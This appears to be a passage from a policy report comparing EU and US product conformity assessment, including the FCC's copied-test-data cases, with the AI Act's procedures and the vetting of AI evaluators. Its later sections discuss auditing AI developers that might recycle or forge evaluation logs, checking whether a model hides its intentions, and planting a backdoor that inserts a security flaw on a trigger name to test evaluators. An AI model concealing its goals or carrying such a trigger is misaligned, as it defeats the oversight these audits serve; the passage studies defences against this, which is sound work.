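Manufacturers that followed the standards were already declaring conformity themselves, and the 2004 law let those that did not follow them do the same. Evidence from this second group is the hardest for an authority to judge, because it may rest on a method nobody else uses. The EU accepted this difficulty for products whose failures mostly interfere with broadcasts. Market surveillance has to establish how many declared products actually comply.

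The EMC Directive's early years also suggest that missing a start date is not unique to AI. The 1989 directive let manufacturers keep using older national rules until the end of 1992, but a 1992 amendment extended the period to the end of 1995.

### Radio equipment and partly accepted standards

If the washing machine has Wi-Fi, the Radio Equipment Directive applies instead. Its maker can still use Module A for electrical safety and EMC, whatever standards it follows. For efficient use of the radio spectrum and some extra requirements, including cybersecurity, the maker can use Module A only if it applies cited harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, the maker needs a notified body to examine the design or approve its full quality assurance system. The EU kept the approach of the 1989 EMC law for the requirements where a failure can do the most damage.

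The cybersecurity requirements that apply to many internet-connected radio products from August 2025 tested this arrangement. A three-part standard, EN 18031, sets out how to meet them. The Commission cited it in January 2025, but with restrictions. Parts of the standard would allow a product whose user never sets a password, and the Commission refused the presumption of conformity for such a product. Other restrictions covered parental controls on toys and childcare products, and the security of updates for equipment that handles money.

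A maker of a Wi-Fi washing machine could therefore require a password and keep using Module A, or leave passwords optional and go to a notified body. This is a useful way to handle a standard that is mostly ready. Manufacturers could rely on the sound parts six months before the rules applied, while products that relied on the doubtful parts went to a notified body. It worked because the Commission could identify the specific clauses that were too weak.

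### What the AI Act took from product law

The AI Act uses these parts for high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or for identifying people by their faces. Articles 9 to 15 contain the essential requirements, which cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They also describe results in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. In its standardisation request, the European Commission ties the presumption of conformity to these seven articles.

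The internal control procedure in Annex VI is the counterpart of Module A. The provider checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, that the technical documentation shows compliance with the requirements, and that its development process matches the documentation. The provider then declares conformity and applies the CE mark. The documentation must include test reports, but the provider picks the metrics and thresholds until standards are more specific.

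Under Annex VII of the AI Act, a notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and documentation. This assessment goes considerably further than Module B does for EMC. The notified body can examine the training and test data, ask for more tests or run its own, and, as a last resort, get access to the trained model. It also audits the provider periodically.

Article 43 of the AI Act determines which procedure applies. For biometric systems (remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition), the Act uses the same approach as the Radio Equipment Directive. A provider may choose internal control if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or the "common specifications" the Commission can adopt where standards are missing. Otherwise it must use a notified body. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, as it did with EN 18031, the notified body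 is compulsory only for the restricted part.

For the other uses on the Act's high-risk list, including hiring, credit scoring and education, internal control is the only procedure, even if no standard exists. In the Act's preamble, legislators explained that existing certifiers had experience of product safety but not of these different kinds of risk, so outside assessment should be limited at first. That description is fair, but it means a hiring tool gets the least demanding procedure partly because certifiers lack the experience to carry out a stricter one.

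Products such as medical devices still follow the conformity assessment procedure in their own product law, with the AI Act's requirements added. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and clarified how it fits together with the product laws. Where a product law lets manufacturers avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards, the manufacturer of a product with high-risk AI can do so only if it also applies standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

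The Omnibus also dealt with products that need outside assessment only because of radio interference. The Radio Equipment Directive is among the product laws that can make an AI component high-risk, so a notified body's review of a Wi-Fi radio might have helped to put the product's AI in that category. Now a review that concerns only spectrum or interference, with no effect on health and safety, does not count towards that classification. The Omnibus also excludes functions used only for convenience or performance, so an AI feature that just chooses a wash cycle would not be high-risk anyway.

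The table shows when each law requires an outside body.

| Law and product | Standards applied in full | Standards missing or partly applied |
|---|---|---|
| EMC Directive of 1989, most equipment | Manufacturer declares | Competent body must provide a report or certificate |
| EMC rules since the 2004 directive | Manufacturer declares | Manufacturer declares, with its own assessment |
| Radio Equipment Directive, spectrum use | Manufacturer may declare | Notified body required |
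| AI Act, biometric systems | Provider may use internal control | Notified body required |
| AI Act, hiring and other listed uses | Internal control | Internal control |

### One cited standard by late 2026

The biometric row matters only once there are standards to apply, and those are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which the standards bodies missed. The briefing gives the extended deadline as August 2025, while a presentation published by the Council of the EU gives August 2026. Most of the standards were not ready by either date.

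EN 18286, on quality management systems, was the first standard to arrive. According to Digital Policy Alert, a site that tracks regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the standard's effect when it announces that it "changes everything". The standard mainly supports Article 17, which requires a provider to have a quality management system, and Articles 9 to 15 still have no cited standard. If the rules applied today, a provider of facial recognition that had applied EN 18286 perfectly would still need a notified body.

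Other drafts are further behind. According to Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official quality website, the committee responsible for AI has published 18 documents and is working on 35 more, but the 18 include technical reports and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists. The main draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for national comment in May 2026. The cybersecurity draft listed in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* went out the same month, more than eight months late, and publication is planned for January 2027. The logging draft in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* reached the same stage more than 15 months late, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027.

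The Omnibus postponed the application dates because of these delays and because member states were slow to set up their authorities. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and biometrics now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. If the logging standard appears on schedule and the Commission takes as long to cite it as it took with EN 18286, providers will have about three months to use it before December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, so providers have a reason to launch early.

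CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up standards development through exceptional measures, described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A draft that gets a positive result when national bodies comment on it can skip the final vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. A small group would also finish the most delayed drafts. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Their concern is reasonable, because a flaw already raised in the comments could remain in the published standard. The Commission's review before citation is a partial safeguard.

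Outsiders have also questioned who writes the standards. After an exchange with the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on the AI committee, a complaint was made to the European Ombudsman. In November 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Who writes the standards matters more for AI than for washing machines. Engineers who set an emission limit also make trade-offs, but people writing a standard for hiring software may have to decide how much unequal treatment of applicants is tolerable.

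### General-purpose models fall outside

None of these procedures applies to a frontier model itself, because the AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. A model doesn't need a declaration of conformity, a CE mark or assessment by a notified body, and its developer doesn't need approval to release it. Conformity assessment begins only when someone builds a high-risk system on the model.

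Under the amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), the developer has other duties instead, wherever it is based. It must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must also evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

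The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. It is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. Under the code's safety chapter, developers commit to writing a framework for managing risk, evaluating each model against it, and reporting the results to the EU's AI Office, which is part of the Commission. Much of the chapter concerns how developers organise this work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses one commitment, under which a developer must decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that the system functions. The developer must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power.

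The Code does not give a presumption of conformity. A developer can rely on it to demonstrate compliance if the Commission has assessed it as adequate, but the Omnibus describes its legal effect as limited. The Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but by October 2026 it had not requested standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's briefing. A developer that follows the Code therefore has a recognised argument that it complies, whereas the washing machine's maker is presumed to comply until an authority shows otherwise.

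The AI Office has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer, test the model if the documents are not enough, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

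The Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers over systems, separate from its powers over models. If one company develops both the model and the system, as with many chatbots, the AI Office usually supervises the system in place of national authorities. It can inspect offices, copy records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. If such a system needs assessment by a notified body, the AI Office is responsible for the assessment but must delegate the work to one. If a frontier developer sold facial recognition built on its own model, a notified body would therefore assess the facial recognition system but not the model.

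### Standards without settled methods

Bisconti and Galisai explain why the standards are hard to write. A standard needs a stable method that independent people can apply with consistent results, and AI evaluation often lacks one. Fixing the settings that control a model's randomness makes its answers more repeatable, but may produce conditions unlike real use. Providers often depend on data that others collected. Benchmarks can reward superficial patterns, and a small change in the data can cause a large drop in performance. A model may also change after the assessment. For many systems, nobody can explain the internal workings well enough for the explanation to count as proof of safety.

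The AI institutes' joint exercises support much of this argument, since scores depended on how much help each institute gave the model. The argument is weaker for narrow systems. A facial recognition system has a fixed task, so an evaluator can count how often it matches the wrong person in a fixed set of photographs, although choosing a representative set is difficult.

One answer is to standardise the process instead of the result, as EN 18286 does. An assessor can check whether a company has assigned responsibilities, tested before release and kept logs, even if nobody agrees on the right test. Bisconti and Galisai would add an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence, which the provider updates when it retrains the model. Such rules can stay useful for years, but a company selling hiring software could follow every procedure, choose an undemanding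 test and sell a system that ranks applicants badly. An equivalent standard for the washing machine would require its maker to have a plan for measuring emissions but let the maker choose the limit.

Bisconti and Galisai propose that general standards define families of tests and that separate standards for each sector set the thresholds. For example, a standard for clinical software might require it to detect a minimum share of real cases, while one for rail would use the same kinds of test with different limits. EMC already works roughly this way, with common CISPR standards for instruments and methods, and product standards for appliances or computers. The approach suits high-risk systems because each has an intended purpose. It doesn't fit a general-purpose model, which may help with both medical questions and programming tasks, so no single sector's standard can set its thresholds.

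The Commission can also adopt common specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver, and these give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. They would end the wait, but officials would face the same shortage of methods as the committees, probably with fewer engineers. The Code of Practice is a safer interim document because the AI Office can still disagree with a provider that follows it. Bisconti and Galisai also suggest that where nobody knows the right threshold, standards could require providers to release a system in stages and watch for early signs of harm. This makes sense for a tool that a hospital can try on one ward, but it offers less protection against a model that could help someone make a weapon, because one early user might be enough to cause the harm.

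Revising standards faster would help with tests that go out of date. But the presumption of conformity applies to the edition the Commission has cited, and EN 18286 was cited three months after it was adopted, on top of the time for drafting and comments. A standard could avoid this delay by requiring providers to use a regularly updated library of tests, as Bisconti and Galisai propose for simulated threats. The Commission would then have to either review every update, which would bring back much of the delay, or grant a presumption for tests it has not reviewed.

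### Presumption before the tests are mature

A presumption of conformity decides who has to prove a mistake. In EMC an authority that doubts a washing machine can buy one and measure it by the same method as the maker. The result is not exact. With the standard deviation of 2.2 dB between laboratories in Carobbi's 2026 comparison, two competent laboratories could differ by

1.96 × √2 × 2.2 = 6.1 dB

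before the gap became larger than 95% of such differences. That is about a factor of two in field strength, which is a lot, but the cost of leaving a borderline machine on sale is small.

The earlier assumption for an AI agent was that results have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points across competent evaluators' setups. If the authority used the provider's tasks and results varied little between runs, the same formula would give a margin of about 17 points. A provider that reported a 90% pass rate could then defend itself against an authority that measured 75%, since the difference might come from the setup. The authority could reduce this uncertainty by getting the provider's code and logs, and the AI Office can order access to both. Without them, the presumption would protect a weak AI system much more than it protects a washing machine that emits too much interference.

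Citing a standard early would do more harm for biometric systems than for hiring tools, because citation also makes the notified body optional for biometric systems. If the Commission cited a robustness standard whose tests were too easy, providers could pass them and avoid the only outside review before sale, just when that review would be most valuable. Hiring tools don't need a notified body anyway, but an authority would still find it harder to challenge a bad tool.

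A presumption of conformity is therefore safer for some requirements than for others. It seems acceptable now for Article 17, because the law requires a management system and the standard describes one. It also seems acceptable for logging, because an assessor can check whether a record exists and contains the right fields. But until several laboratories have applied the accuracy and robustness tests to the same system and obtained similar results, the Commission could restrict those clauses and cite the rest of the standard, as it did with passwords in EN 18031. A notified body would then have to review accuracy and robustness for biometric systems. It might not have a better test, but it could at least question the provider's choice of test.

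The strongest objection to caution is that without standards, each provider has to invent its own evidence, which is expensive for small companies and hard for authorities to compare. The lack of standards has already led the EU to postpone the Act's high-risk requirements, so hiring tools will face no tests under them for 16 months. But the duty to comply can take effect before there is a standard that gives a presumption of conformity. The 1989 EMC Directive had a procedure for products without a standard, and the AI Act has one too. A provider can document and defend its own method, like the washing machine's maker with its factory hall.

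For frontier models, the Commission would gain little from a harmonised standard at present. A developer can already cite the Code in its defence, and the AI Office can change what it accepts as adequate testing when a new model makes the old tests too easy. This leaves developers less certain of what is required, but they are large companies that can afford to explain their methods.

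## Copied test data from accredited laboratories and the vetting of AI evaluators

A router's certificate depends on measurements that the certification body did not make and the FCC rarely repeats. In June and July 2026, the FCC tentatively found that two accredited laboratories had submitted identical test data for different products. AI evaluators have no accreditation system yet, so anyone designing one has reason to ask why the existing checks on laboratories missed such a simple problem.

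### Who checks the laboratories

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for laboratories, requires a laboratory to have competent staff for each kind of test, calibrate its instruments, use suitable methods, and keep records that would let someone repeat the work. The laboratory must also stop customers and owners from influencing its results. ISO/IEC 17065 sets similar requirements for bodies that certify products, including the American TCBs. It also requires someone who took no part in the testing to review the evidence.

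An accreditation body checks at least every two years whether a laboratory meets the standard, usually by visiting it, watching tests and reading a sample of its records. The FCC says it recognises four accreditation bodies for laboratories in the United States, including the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA). The FCC then decides whether to recognise each accredited laboratory, and it had recognised about 600 by spring 2026.

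Under a mutual recognition agreement, two governments accept test results from each other's laboratories, and sometimes approvals from each other's certification bodies. The FCC takes part in eight such agreements, so a laboratory in Germany or Japan that its own authorities have vouched for can test a router for the American market. Since a rule change in 2014, the FCC has also accepted laboratories in countries that have no agreement with the United States, such as China, provided that an accreditation body it recognises has approved them. A2LA and two other American bodies approve laboratories in China. TCBs must still be in the United States or a partner country.

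### SLG-CPC and Shenzhen STS

The FCC's *Order Instituting Proceeding to Withdraw Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026) concerns SLG-CPC, a laboratory in Dongguan, China. A2LA had accredited it, the FCC had recognised it in 2021, and its reports supported about 300 applications. In March 2026 an FCC engineer asked it to explain several groups of reports that contained the same data for different products. SLG-CPC did not dispute the finding and listed 21 more product identifiers with identical reports. The FCC counted 33 suspect reports covering 30 products, three of which appear in two groups. The laboratory gave the root cause as "inadequate, non-systematic review procedures carried out by review staff".

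Shenzhen STS was a much bigger laboratory, also accredited by A2LA, with about 4,100 applications since the FCC recognised it in 2017. A second FCC order with the same title, from July 2026, says the agency first asked about eight of its reports and then found at least 40. One pair of identical reports covered wireless earbuds and a mini PC, and another group covered a smartphone and two car diagnostic tools. The laboratory's quality director said that engineers had reused a report template without replacing the attached data and images, and that reviewers had missed the mistake as the workload grew.

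This explanation seems incomplete. According to the same statement, the laboratory's original records and test software also contained duplicate data. If engineers had only edited the reports carelessly, the original records should still have contained the correct measurements for each product. The statement is hard to follow, perhaps because of translation, but the order doesn't mention the laboratory producing any correct data.

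The FCC "tentatively" determined that both laboratories had wilfully provided false results. Legally, "wilfully" includes "careless disregard" of the rules, so the agency does not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive it. In the orders, the laboratories accept that the data were duplicates but blame poor checking. The agency's press releases describe these responses less carefully. The FCC's *In Latest 'Bad Labs' Move, Chairman Carr Announces Enforcement Action* (2026) states that SLG-CPC "admitted" copying and pasting data. The FCC's *Chairman Carr Announces National Security Enforcement Actions* (2026) states that Shenzhen STS "conceded" it had submitted falsified reports.

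Each laboratory had 35 days to argue for keeping its recognition, which gave SLG-CPC until mid-July and Shenzhen STS until late August. A search in early December found no final decision in either case.

The orders also contain no claim that any of the products broke the emission limits. Some may comply, but nobody can tell from a file that contains another product's measurements.

The suspect reports amount to roughly 11% of SLG-CPC's applications and 1% of those from Shenzhen STS. Both shares could understate the problem, because this kind of check finds only duplicates and would miss a laboratory that made up new numbers for every product.

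### Why the copying got through

A copied report can look normal on its own. Many of the products had the same kind of radio, such as Bluetooth, so their reports would contain similar tables and graphs, with plausible values below the limits. The copying becomes obvious only when someone compares two reports.

Suppose readings from two similar products differ with a standard deviation of 1 dB, and the laboratory reports them to the nearest 0.1 dB. The chance that one pair of readings matches exactly is about

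0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, or 4%

where 0.4 is the height of the normal curve at its centre. If the errors are independent, the chance that ten pairs all match is 0.04¹⁰, or about one in 100 trillion. Real readings are not fully independent, but a long run of exact matches between a pair of earbuds and a mini PC still has no innocent physical explanation.

The orders do not name the TCBs that approved the products or explain why they missed the duplicates. The most likely reason is that a TCB reviews one application at a time. The first characters of an FCC identifier show which company holds the certificate, and these characters differ in all but one of the groups, so the matching reports mostly belonged to different customers, who may have used different TCBs. A TCB that received only one of the two reports had nothing to compare it with. A TCB that received both could have found the match by searching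 its own files, but checking an application against the technical rules doesn't require one to do so.

The accreditation visits had little chance of catching it either. Shenzhen STS supported roughly 900 applications in an average two-year period. Suppose 900 reports included five copied pairs, and an assessor read 20 reports chosen at random. The chance of picking both reports from any one of those pairs would be about

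5 × (20/900) × (19/899) = 0.0023, or 0.2%

An assessor who compared each report with the laboratory's original data would need to see only the copied report in a pair, which raises the chance of detection to about 11%. This works only if the original data is genuine. Under the two-year rule, Shenzhen STS should have had at least four reassessments before the FCC wrote to it.

Accreditation is better evidence that a laboratory can do the work than that it did the work on a particular day. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission raised a similar concern in January 2026, in a statement that the FCC quotes, when it said that it could not rely on "self-attestations or paper compliance alone" in countries without the rule of law. The concern also applies in countries with the rule of law, because laboratories there can be overworked.

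Commercial ties might also weaken the TCB's review. The FCC considered barring TCBs from reviewing tests by laboratories that share their owner, but decided in April 2026 not to adopt the ban for now. Neither order suggests that common ownership played a part in these cases.

The FCC has not explained how it noticed the first duplicates, but it could confirm them because it keeps the test reports that TCBs send it. At Shenzhen STS, a further search raised the count from eight to at least 40. The 4,100 applications form about 8.4 million pairs, which are far too many for a person to compare, but software can do it easily. In its April order, the FCC asked for comments on a suggestion that it needs a more modern database to investigate evasions. Most of the reports are public, so a competitor or journalist could run the same comparison.

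### Who owns the laboratory and where it is

The FCC also restricts who may own a laboratory, even if all its measurements are accurate. It does not recognise a laboratory, TCB or accreditation body that a prohibited entity, such as the Chinese government, owns, controls or directs (FCC, 2025). A stake of 10% counts as ownership, and laboratories must report any stake of 5% or more. By June 2026 the agency had refused or withdrawn recognition for 23 laboratories under these rules.

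A 24th case shows how strict the 10% threshold is. The Swiss testing company SGS owns 85% of SGS-CSTC Shenzhen through its Hong Kong subsidiary, and a Chinese state-owned company owns the other 15%. According to the FCC's July 2026 order on the case, the laboratory argued that the state-owned company cannot control its work because SGS appoints seven of the ten directors and the general manager. The FCC pointed out that the Chinese shareholder appoints the chairman and the deputy general manager. *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake* (D'Attaray, 2026) reports that the agency withdrew recognition on 13 November because the stake exceeded the threshold. In the order opening the case, the FCC did not accuse the laboratory of any false measurement.

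The FCC went further on 29 October 2026, when it voted unanimously to stop recognising laboratories, TCBs and accreditation bodies in countries without a reciprocal agreement. The ban takes effect on 1 December 2028 and covers all laboratories in China, whoever owns them. *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment* (Neenan, 2026) cites agency data showing that Chinese laboratories tested more than 82% of the new devices approved in 2025. In an April statement, an FCC commissioner blamed the agency's decision to drop reciprocity about a decade earlier.

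Supporters give several reasons for the ban. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr, quoted in Evertiq's *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026), said that laboratories see confidential product information, often months before launch. The think tank FDD (2026) argues that the lack of an agreement limits oversight and American laboratories' access to the Chinese market. The FCC says it can compel answers from companies under American law, whereas some foreign firms have used the rules on serving legal papers abroad to avoid accountability.

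China's Commerce Ministry objects that the ban will raise testing costs and slow new products. According to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to revoke FCC restrictions on China-based testing, certification bodies* (2026), the ministry also said it had repeatedly proposed talks on mutual recognition but received a negative response. Chi (2026), in *US FCC vote to bar Chinese testing labs amounts to non-market tactic*, quotes Chinese experts who expect supply chain disruption, although the article comes from a state-run newspaper. A trade group of US laboratories also asked the FCC before the vote to narrow the rule's wording, as Law360's *FCC Urged To Revise Test Rule Language* reports. Several companies had earlier told the agency it should target bad laboratories instead of whole countries.

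There are reasonable legal and trade arguments for the ban, but it is a weak remedy for copied data, because an engineer in Texas can reuse a report template as easily as an engineer in Shenzhen. The ban would also shift more work to laboratories in the United States and countries with mutual recognition agreements. These tested about 16% of new devices in 2024 and would need roughly six times that capacity to test them all. Shenzhen STS partly blamed a growing workload for its mistakes. A better defence would be to compare every new report with the stored ones, whichever country it comes from.

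### Evaluators inside AI developers

An EMC laboratory usually needs only a sample of the product and some technical documents. AI evaluators often need much more, including versions of a model without safeguards, internal logs and staff who can explain them. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they were letting outside evaluators work inside their companies.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes how six staff from the non-profit evaluator METR have access similar to an Anthropic employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announces agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but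 OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The table compares these arrangements with a laboratory's work on a router.

| Feature | Laboratory testing a router | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tester? | Manufacturer | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Access | Sample and technical documents | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
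| Who publishes the findings? | FCC, when the TCB grants the certificate | METR | The assessors |
| What can the company hold back? | Material the FCC treats as confidential | Narrow redactions, but no veto | Confidential information; it can also request a delay |
| Who checks the tester's competence? | Accreditation body, at least every two years | No established body | No established body |

Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison fits their access, but it fits their authority less well. A bank examiner works for a regulator, and the bank cannot send the examiner away. METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company invited them, and they cannot order changes.

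Payment can also affect independence. Router makers pay their laboratories, and accreditation is supposed to limit the resulting pressure. METR said in 2025 that it had not accepted payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although some had given it free model access and computing credits. An evaluator that refuses fees may still avoid conflict with a developer because it needs access to the next model.

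A fixed limit like the FCC's 10% ownership threshold would be simple to enforce, but it would not work for evaluators' income. If an evaluator's revenue came equally from five frontier developers, each would provide 20%. A 10% cap would exclude every evaluator that earned most of its revenue from this work. A ban on AI developers owning shares in evaluators, or on evaluators' staff owning shares in the developers they assess, would be easier to meet.

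### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing*, so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, broadly like the outside testing that some developers already arrange. At higher levels, auditors get more access and time and rely less on what the company tells them. At AAL-4, verification is continuous and should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors, which would make it strong enough to support an international treaty. They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

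The copied EMC reports help show what these levels mean in practice. An AI developer that releases a new version every few months might be tempted to attach the previous version's results, especially if the tests are slow and the two versions seem alike. An auditor who received only a summary would probably miss this. An auditor who could pick runs at random from the developer's logs and repeat them would have a good chance of finding it, unless the developer had also forged the logs, which only the highest level is meant to address.

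METR seems to have the kind of access at Anthropic that the higher audit levels need. But six people cannot examine everything in a large company, and an audit's level depends on what the auditors check as well as what they are allowed to see. An audit report should therefore state which claims the auditors verified from original records and which they accepted from the company.

A high assurance level would not mean that a model was safe, because a developer could follow an undemanding framework perfectly.

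### Which parts of ISO/IEC 17025 fit evaluators now

The impartiality rules in ISO/IEC 17025 could apply to AI evaluators almost unchanged. They require a laboratory to keep looking for risks to its impartiality and to reduce the ones it finds. Whatever the quality of its tests, an evaluator could publish its funding, any free computing it receives, its staff's shareholdings, and recent staff moves between it and the developers whose models it tests. These disclosures would be especially useful in a small field where people change jobs often.

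AI evaluators could also adopt the existing rules on records. The standard requires laboratories to record original observations when they make them, and to keep the earlier version when they change something. An evaluator could store every transcript with the model version and time, then deposit with someone else a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The fingerprint would prove that a transcript had not changed since the deposit, but not that it was genuine to begin with.

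Duplicate transcripts would be as revealing as duplicate data in EMC reports. A model's long answers usually vary between runs, so identical thousand-word transcripts attributed to two models would need an explanation. Matching short answers, such as two models both choosing option B, are not suspicious. Software that compares new results with old ones should therefore focus on long outputs and detailed logs.

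AI evaluators could already adopt some of the staff competence requirements for laboratories. A laboratory has to define the skills each test requires and authorise particular people to carry it out. An evaluator could do the same, for example by requiring a virologist to grade answers about viruses and a security specialist to check a sandbox. It is harder to say what qualifies someone to investigate whether a model is hiding its intentions, because the field is new and experts disagree about the methods. An evaluator can still document its staff's experience and let outsiders judge it.

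Proficiency tests, in which many laboratories measure the same object and compare results, could start small. A coordinator could send evaluators a common set of tasks and identical copies of a model with published weights. Each evaluator would run everything itself, unlike in the AI institutes' later joint exercises, and would report its score before seeing anyone else's.

Evaluators could agree with each other and still be wrong. For some tests, the coordinator could create a known answer by training a fault into the model. Suppose each evaluator received ten models, five of them trained to insert a security flaw when a request contained a certain company's name. An evaluator that flipped a coin for each model would classify at least nine correctly only about 1% of the time. Such a test would reveal incompetent evaluators and those that raise too many false alarms. But planted faults may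 be easier to find than accidental ones, so a good score would not guarantee success on a real frontier model.

### What needs a validated method first

Accreditation covers only named tests, such as radiated emissions under a particular standard. ISO/IEC 17025 also allows a laboratory to use its own method instead of a published standard if it first validates the method by showing that it is fit for its intended use.

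Some AI tests could meet this requirement soon. For example, an evaluator measuring how often a model refuses a fixed set of prohibited requests could have several people grade the same answers, repeat the runs on different days, check that small changes in wording do not dominate the result, and publish the remaining uncertainty. Accreditation for that test would be useful to customers, as long as the evaluator did not present the test as a measure of general safety.

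The most important tests are much further away. To validate a biological-weapons test, an evaluator would need to show that the score predicts how much a model actually helps novices, and even the trial with 153 people was too small to measure that help clearly. Evaluators also lack good estimates of measurement uncertainty in agent tests, and they have no equivalent of the chain of calibrations that leads to a national standard.

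Full accreditation at this stage could do harm. A certificate would suggest that an evaluator's dangerous-capability results are as dependable as a laboratory's measurements, and governments might rely on those results when deciding whether to allow a release. Accreditation would also favour methods that accreditors know how to check, such as large automatic benchmarks, over having skilled investigators read transcripts and notice something odd. A limited scheme that checked evaluators' impartiality, records and staff, and stated clearly that it did not endorse their tests, would avoid most of this risk. AI developers could help by giving priority to evaluators that joined it.

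Any such scheme should also apply the lesson of the FCC's cases and check finished work between scheduled visits. An AI accreditor would have far fewer reports than the FCC receives, so it could compare a large share of them with their original transcripts. It could choose the reports itself and ask for the files without warning.

### Access and confidentiality

Carr's argument against Chinese laboratories, that testers see secret products early, also applies to AI evaluators. METR now works inside two competing developers, and its staff could learn about unreleased models at both. A stolen copy of a model's weights would be worth far more than a router's design and could give an attacker a model without safeguards. These risks are good reasons to control evaluators' access but not to deny it, because an evaluator who sees only the public version may miss the most important problems.

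Much of the conflict disappears if evaluators run tests and read logs on the developer's own computers and take nothing away, including the weights. Evaluators could also tell the developer who has access and where those people work. The FCC introduced a similar rule in 2026, requiring laboratories and TCBs to disclose the number and location of employees who do testing or certification. The drawback of working on the developer's computers is that the developer could see what the evaluators are looking at and might even alter what they find, so evaluators should be able to keep their plans private and choose their samples at the last moment.

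Redactions are acceptable if readers can tell how much they matter. A developer has a fair claim to remove an unfixed security weakness or the details of a biology question, but a much weaker claim to remove a finding because competitors would use it in their advertising. An evaluator could mark every redaction, give the general reason, and say whether its conclusion would look different with the missing text. An AI regulator could receive the complete report, as the FCC does. A store of complete reports would also help the regulator spot recycled results, but it would need better security than most government offices have.

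Publication delays also need a firm limit, perhaps a few weeks, which may be enough time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it. OpenAI can only request a delay, but an assessor that hopes to get access to the company next year may find it hard to refuse.

The developer's power to end the arrangement may matter more than its power to edit a report. The FCC must give a laboratory written notice and at least 30 days to respond before withdrawing recognition, and it publishes its reasons. An AI evaluator that loses access has whatever protection its contract provides. Developers could agree to announce each termination and let the evaluator publish its own account. That would discourage them from dropping an evaluator over an unwelcome finding, without requiring them to reveal anything about their models.

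## What market surveillance found and how it would work for AI models

Under the EMC Directive, a manufacturer can sell a product before anyone outside the company has read its test report, so the first independent measurement often happens after the product is on sale, if at all. National authorities in Europe have run joint campaigns to check how many of these self-declared products comply, and found that compliance was poor for some products and fairly good for others.

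### How the joint campaigns choose products

The authorities work together through EMC ADCO. For each campaign they agree on one kind of product, and each authority obtains a few models, measures their emissions and checks their paperwork. EMC ADCO's *Report on the 14th Joint Cross-Border EMC Market Surveillance Campaign* (2022) describes how 14 authorities examined 78 USB hubs costing between €1.82 and €189.99. They tested each hub against the standard named in its declaration and compared the reading with the limit, without adding anything for measurement uncertainty. A shared database helped them avoid testing the same hub twice. Expensive hubs were no more likely to comply than cheap ones.

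The group tends to pick products it already has reason to worry about. According to EMC ADCO's *Final Report on the 4th Joint Cross-Border EMC Market Surveillance Campaign*, several authorities had received complaints about severe interference from LED lighting before they chose it for the 2011 campaign. EMC ADCO's *Report on the 13th Joint Cross-Border EMC Market Surveillance Campaign* (2021) states that microwave ovens ranked first in an assessment of possible targets.

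Within the chosen product group, inspectors usually aim for a "quasi-random" selection that covers the whole price range and all countries of origin. They did this for solar inverters, which convert the direct current from solar panels into mains power (EMC ADCO's *Report on the 11th Joint Cross-Border EMC Market Surveillance Campaign* (2020)), and when they checked LED lighting for a second time (EMC ADCO's *Report on the 12th Joint Cross-Border EMC Market Surveillance Campaign* (2020)).

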